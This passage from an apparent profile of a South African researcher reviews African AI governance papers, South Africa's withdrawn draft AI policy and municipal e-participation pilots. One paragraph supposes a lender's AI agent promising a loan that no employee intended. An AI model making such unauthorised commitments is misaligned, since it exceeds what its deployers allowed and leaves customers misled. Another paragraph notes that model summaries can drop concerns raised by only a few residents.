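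The authors themselves give some reasons to doubt the case for relying on existing law. They could not tell whether Rwanda had carried out any of its child online protection policy four years after publishing it, and they report that laws on access to official information often go unenforced. McCrindle recounts that Google and Meta, in a dispute with South Africa's Information Regulator, which enforces the data protection act, have argued that South African law does not apply to them. Their argument weakens the case for existing law, but they would probably make it against a new AI act too.

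The team acknowledges that its choice of countries is biased towards southern and eastern Africa and towards English. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, is missing, and two added countries cannot represent West and North Africa. The team also looked for rules that might be useful and did not count the harms that no rule covers. Its findings therefore support its claim that governments overlook useful law better than they would support a claim that this law is enough.

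### When the software acts

Plantinga and colleagues also objected to the way governments write about AI. In its strategy, Mauritius expected AI to "learn, reason and decide" at near-human levels. Egypt's strategy has a category called "AI decides, human implements", which includes detecting pipeline leaks and predicting commodity prices. The researchers thought such language exaggerates AI's autonomy and can make local officials feel they have little power over it.

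They finished the paper in March 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. That length was about one hour in March 2025 and has grown rapidly since. The tasks are mostly in software, but an AI agent working through a long job chooses many of the steps itself. The language criticised in the paper is now much less of an exaggeration of what AI can do.

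Their point about responsibility still holds. An agent's independence is no reason to excuse the organisation that deployed it, and Botswana's clause on automated messages already points to that organisation. But the exception for faulty execution becomes more troublesome. If a lender's agent promises the shopkeeper a loan that no employee intended, the lender has a stronger incentive to call the promise a malfunction. Model risk management would also need to change, since an agent that may act differently each time is harder to test than a score. AI-specific amendments look justified on these points, and the authors' method would help find the clauses that need them.

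### The case for AI-specific measures

A year after the *Data & Policy* paper, Plantinga, Gastrow and 23 others published a white paper with a more urgent programme. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) calls for an African AI safety institute, an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, and an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages. It also calls for policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable first, and for wider public education about AI.

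Segun and colleagues draw part of their evidence from an international index of government and civil society activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability, which recorded some in only 11 of 41 African countries. The index counted only work specific to AI, so a country with strict rules on the models banks use might still score nothing. But they also describe work that existing regulators are poorly placed to do. A data protection office that can investigate a leaked database is unlikely to have the staff or computing power to test what the most advanced models can do, or to spot a deepfake spreading in Oromo before it provokes violence.

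The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, and treat these laws as starting points. Plantinga and colleagues allow for new institutions where old ones fall short. Existing law is the better basis where a regulator already supervises the activity, as with credit, insurance and pollution. Most countries have no regulator that evaluates advanced models, so a new body for that work would duplicate little. A single continental institute would also cost less than dozens of national ones, though it could easily become dependent on foreign donors and on computing power that others control.

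### South Africa's unfinished policy

South Africa came close to adopting the approach Plantinga and colleagues had recommended. In February 2026 the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) that the government had rejected a single AI regulator and would have existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors. On 10 April the government gazetted the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) and gave the public until 10 June to comment.

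The consultation lasted 16 days. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April because it contained fabricated sources, which News24 had discovered. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). A gazette of 12 June made the withdrawal formal, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The fabricated sources discredited the draft but are not evidence against its plan to use existing regulators. They do suggest that the department lacked the basic capacity that Plantinga and colleagues wanted governments to build first.

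The replacement draft is running late. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported in September that Malatsi had committed to submitting it to Cabinet by the end of March 2027. Public comment will follow only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. The department still aims to finalise the policy by the end of the financial year, also in March 2027, which looks unrealistic.

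Meanwhile, President Cyril Ramaphosa started a second process in November 2026. After a week in the United States, he gave his government 90 days to write a national AI action plan. The plan is to cover AI in public services, investment in data centres, local AI capabilities, and preparation for risks and disruption. A team led by the Presidency is to coordinate the work across government. Mzekandaba (2026), in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*, noted that it was unclear how the plan would fit with the AI policy. If both keep to their timetables, the plan will come first.

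This looks like the duplication that the 2024 paper warned about, with two parts of government working on the same subject at once. The sources of advice also differ from the paper's. In SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026), Ramaphosa speaks of learning from those who have already adopted AI, and the delegation had met mainly technology companies, investors and academics. These groups can explain what AI does, but know much less about how South Africa's credit, privacy or pollution rules have worked.

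Parliament may take a third route by passing a dedicated AI act. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that members are considering one, and that officials working on the redraft told Parliament's communications committee in November that they had no mandate to discuss it. Such an act could give new duties and money to South Africa's existing regulators or create another one.

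## Digital participation in municipalities and Plantinga's present role

Since 2022 Plantinga has worked with South African municipalities on e-participation, the use of digital tools to let residents influence public planning, budgets and policy. In his work on law, he had advised governments to build on their existing rules. The municipal project began with a different plan, but he and his colleagues came to give similar advice about technology.

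South African law requires municipalities to involve residents in drawing up the integrated development plan, which sets local priorities and guides the budget. COMPACT, a programme that works with 12 municipalities in six provinces, found that municipalities often treat participation as a "tick box" exercise, that attendance at meetings is falling and that very few young people take part. These findings come from *The COMPACT Programme* (2025), a presentation by the Public Affairs Research Institute (PARI), which helps run the programme.

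### A national platform becomes local pilots

The e-Participation and Policy Modelling Platform for South Africa (ePPMOSA) is meant to strengthen the ways municipalities already consult residents. The national science department conceived it as part of a programme that tests innovations in municipal services, with money from the European Union and South Africa's National Treasury. The HSRC leads the work. According to the HSRC's *e-Participation project*, its partners are the University of KwaZulu-Natal and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR). The partners planned pilots for 2022 to 2025 and built a database of more than 300 technologies and projects, as well as an online toolkit for officials.

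Accounts differ on how many municipalities took part. HSRC's *Empowering participation* describes a plan for six, along with other government bodies, and reports five active partners in May 2023. The project's main article, *How Do Researchers and Public Officials Co-Navigate e-Participation Implementation?* (Ayodele, Plantinga and colleagues, 2025), gives six in the abstract and seven in the text. The department probably admitted seven, because the article breaks that number down into four large metropolitan municipalities and three smaller, more rural ones. The six in the abstract may be left over from the plan.

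The department originally wanted one platform that many municipalities could share. Officials told the researchers that they had few people with the skills to run such a system, that advanced products cost too much, and that no single design would suit every community. The team gave up the shared platform and let each municipality start from what it had, usually a website and some social media accounts.

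"Policy modelling", the other half of the project's name, broadly means using data to explore what a policy would do before adopting it. The article describes a good deal of consultation but very little modelling.

### What the researchers did and saw

Ayodele and colleagues used participatory action research, in which researchers and the people they study plan a change together, try it, observe what happens and reflect on it before starting again. Their data were the five authors' own written reflections on what they had seen, what they thought mattered and how it had changed over time. They left the views of officials and residents to another part of the project. The article is therefore a good first-hand account of why the project changed course, but much weaker evidence of what officials learned. The authors also acknowledge that their own beliefs about the technology probably shaped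 the results.

The early pilots were small. The team demonstrated software to officials and taught selected residents how the municipality's existing digital channels worked and how they fed into local planning. It then held sessions to find out what the residents had understood. Because municipalities tend to publish their plans as very large documents, the researchers also looked for ways to extract the relevant parts and present them more simply. PARI's *e-Participation in Municipalities and Youth Engagement* (2025), a set of slides from a webinar that April, shows how they did this by using interactive maps instead of static text and starting with only ward priorities and capital spending.

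Many front-line officials wanted to choose and run the tools themselves. Testing something simple gave them the confidence to try something more advanced. The researchers therefore favoured "malleable" technologies, which impose few fixed procedures and have parts that users can replace separately. For example, an official can rewrite the questions in an ordinary web form in a few minutes, but may need a contractor to change a platform that sends every comment through the same approval steps. Ayodele and colleagues hope that malleable technologies will give front-line officials back some of the control that had passed to consultants and developers.

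They concentrated on officials partly because of earlier research by Joshi and McCluskey, who found that officials respond to citizens' messages only when they already care about responding. A reform-minded official can use the messages to persuade colleagues. If that is right, giving residents a better app achieves little without someone inside the municipality who wants to hear from them. The authors admit that concentrating on officials left residents with little part in designing the pilots, so the tools may suit the officials who chose them better than the people expected to use them.

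Officials also wanted to learn from each other. The project held three group workshops instead of the one it had planned, and the researchers arranged smaller exchanges between municipalities that asked for them. Most officials preferred local exchanges to trips abroad, since only a few people could travel and their local counterparts faced similar political and technical problems. But the authors suspect that departments within each municipality had a greater need to talk to one another.

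IT departments may regard a tool that the participation office has found for itself as a "rogue" application. Their concern is reasonable, since they will probably have to secure the tool and connect it to other systems if it becomes popular.

### From a WhatsApp message to a planning decision

Ayodele and colleagues call this way of working bricolage, solving a problem with whatever is at hand, often by using things in ways their makers did not intend. A hypothetical case can combine the tools and obstacles they describe, though they do not follow any single message through a pilot.

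Suppose a municipality has published its draft plan, and a resident sends a WhatsApp voice note in isiZulu about a footbridge that floods every summer. She sends it to a group that her ward councillor set up for announcements. The participation officer, who has no budget for software, has asked councillors to forward such messages. He translates the note, enters it in a web form under the ward and the subject, and finds on a simple dashboard that 14 other people have complained about the same bridge. He takes the total to a planning workshop, where residents agree to make the bridge a ward priority. The roads department estimates the cost, and the council puts the bridge in the budget.

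The officer made a participation platform from a chat group, a form, a dashboard and a meeting rather than buying one. He can replace any of them without losing the rest.

A resident may never send a complaint, either because they have no data left or because they fear the consequences. Some residents told the researchers that they distrusted public platforms because leaked information might lead to victimisation. The councillor may not forward a complaint that makes the ward look neglected, and a new councillor may close the group after an election. If the officer leaves, his colleagues may not know how the form works. If the pilot paid for the dashboard, the municipality has to buy it through its own procurement process, and many officials had already seen promising pilots end at that point. The roads department may also have settled its budget before the comments arrived, so the resident's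 problem may go unfixed even if every earlier step worked.

eThekwini, the metropolitan municipality that includes Durban, has published figures for a similar attempt. Govender and Xaba, in *Assessing eThekwini Municipality's readiness to implement digital platforms*, describe the city's consultation on its 2024/25 plan and budget. They do not mention ePPMOSA, but the city developed the tools with the CSIR. Residents could scan a code and comment through an online form. The meetings drew 6,274 people, who made 161 verbal submissions. Another 90 comments came by email and only 23 through the form.

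Govender and Xaba, who work for the municipality, conclude that residents did not see technology as a viable way to engage. They suggest distrust of government and the lack of free Wi-Fi as reasons. But two digital channels, email and the form, together accounted for 113 of the 274 submissions, or 41%. Residents may have disliked this particular form, which the city had designed without consulting them, more than they disliked writing to the city online. The figures cover only the submissions, not whether any comment changed the plan.

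### The officials a project needs

The participation officer in the example depends on colleagues with quite different jobs. In *Implementing e-Participation in Africa*, Plantinga, Dlamini and Gordon (2024) examined such roles through a desk study of mostly African projects. They asked what officials do in these projects, and whether their different values conflict or complement each other. People often blame failed projects on a clash between the openness of digital initiatives and the habits of bureaucrats.

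They give three examples of the roles a project needs:

- legal specialists, who write guidelines for complying with data protection law
- communications officials, who learn to moderate conversations on social media
- technology developers, who look for new ways to verify people's identity online

A lawyer's caution can prevent mistakes such as publishing a resident's address, even if the communications team sees it as an obstacle. This extends Plantinga and Adams's earlier argument that reformers should find out why cautious values exist before trying to remove them. But a small rural municipality may have one person for all three jobs, or nobody, and would need to share staff with other municipalities or rely on outside help.

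Plantinga, Ayodele and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can e-participation be a transformative innovation in South African policymaking?* that South African initiatives tend to stay within one department, last a short time and have limited influence on policy. They think the usual remedy of making a successful pilot part of the municipality's routine may be too narrow, because meaningful participation changes the relationship between citizens and government, and a municipality can make a tool routine without giving residents more influence.

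They therefore turn to research on "transformative innovation policy", which studies how small experiments grow into changes across a whole system, and compare its twelve sub-processes with existing studies of e-participation. Their answer is tentative. They identify opportunities to make e-participation more effective, but leave the in-depth analysis of South Africa's pilots for later work.

### Later results, and the missing measurements

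From 26 to 28 August 2025, more than 60 officials from municipalities, Parliament, research organisations and other public bodies met in Cape Town for the project's Learning Forum. In an article for the HSRC, Plantinga describes what they had learned from the pilots. Cheap, familiar tools such as WhatsApp, web forms and simple dashboards were easy for other municipalities to copy and reassured senior managers who worried about long-term costs. In one pilot, residents worked in groups to examine planning and budget data and then made joint submissions. The HSRC had also helped municipalities update their public participation policies.

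The article reports no measured effect on policy, though it opens with the claim that digital participation "improves policy responsiveness". It names no plan or budget that changed because of a pilot. It also says that better-structured data made public comments more credible, but this is the team's impression. The updated participation policies are a more tangible result, though they change how municipalities consult residents, not necessarily what they decide. To measure an effect, the team could count the residents' proposals that reached the adopted plan and compare the number with earlier years or with wards that had no pilot.

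Plantinga had been more cautious in May 2024 on the Civic Tech Innovation Network's podcast *Doing online participation right*. Asked about digital platforms and meaningful engagement, he said, "I'm not sure there's clear evidence for that at a significant scale yet". The forum article does not supply that evidence, and a later study gives some reason to share his doubt. Thulare and Maremi (2026) followed a two-year pilot in the City of Mbombela, apparently separate from ePPMOSA, and found that the municipality still relied heavily on traditional methods and used digital platforms mainly to share information.

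Successful digital participation would bring further problems. Plantinga warns of vendor lock-in, when a municipality cannot afford to leave a supplier, and of data lock-out, when it loses access to its own data. Simple tools reduce the risk of vendor lock-in, because the municipality has invested little in any one of them, but they don't remove it. Meta owns WhatsApp, for example, and no municipality can control its prices or rules. Keeping separate copies of residents' comments would make it easier to change channels. It would also make privacy a more pressing concern, because WhatsApp messages include the sender's phone number, and the municipality must handle this information under South Africa's data protection act.

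Plantinga considers language models critical for managing comments in South Africa's many languages. They could save the participation officer hours of translation and help planners compare what different areas want. They also add another step at which residents' concerns can be lost. A model asked to summarise 400 comments might leave out a problem that only three people raised, and whoever writes its instructions influences what the planners read. The article includes no test of how accurately the models handled residents' comments. Officials could guard against such losses by keeping the original messages and asking speakers of each language to check a sample.

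Residents who contribute online also expect to hear how the municipality used their comments. The participation office can thank a resident for writing about a footbridge, but only the roads department can explain why it chose another bridge, so Plantinga wants municipalities to connect their participation data to planning and budgeting. Explaining a refusal may build more trust than staying silent and then inviting residents to comment again.

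### Poorer residents and younger ones

Online consultation can favour people with good phones and money for data, and COMPACT's experience supports this concern. PARI reports that the cost of data and poor Wi-Fi access are major barriers, and that residents want both old and new ways of taking part.

The project recommends that digital tools add to meetings, not replace them. One pilot planned to use its tool in community workshops, where people without a phone could still join the discussion. Ayodele and colleagues also recommend services that use little data, accept voice recordings in local languages and have someone other than the resident pay for the data. They note that existing municipal websites and social media tend to reach older or more affluent people, so most officials designed their pilots for groups that were not taking part, especially the young.

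The reply is convincing as long as the meetings keep their influence. A municipality short of money may hold fewer of them once it has an online form, and the people who lose their meeting are unlikely to fill in the form. The team also recommends free data but does not report having achieved it.

Young people may need more than a new channel to take part. The April 2025 webinar contrasted formal, top-down consultation on regular plans with young people's own petitions and campaigns, which address current issues in friendlier language. The slides suggest that municipalities could work with community journalists, junior councils and local developers, and would need moderators to keep open discussions safe. They name no speaker, so this is best taken as the project's view, but it is close to Plantinga's own. He said on the podcast that experiments led by civil society were possibly more interesting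 than government ones. Yet he has spent most of the project working with government, and Ayodele and colleagues list the lack of wider involvement among the project's main shortcomings.

### Present post

Plantinga still works at the HSRC, but its pages describe his post in different ways. The HSRC's *Doing online participation right* (May 2024) describes him as a senior research manager at the council's Impact Centre. His article on the August 2025 forum places him in the Research, Development, Science and Innovation Division. The HSRC's undated staff page has "Chief Research Specialist" under his name and "Senior Research Manager" in the biography below it. The first title may be newer and the biography out of date, but the page doesn't show which title is current.

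According to the same page, he leads projects on digital policy and platforms and on evidence-informed policymaking. There is no sign that he changed roles in 2026, and no publication or talk by him from that year was found.
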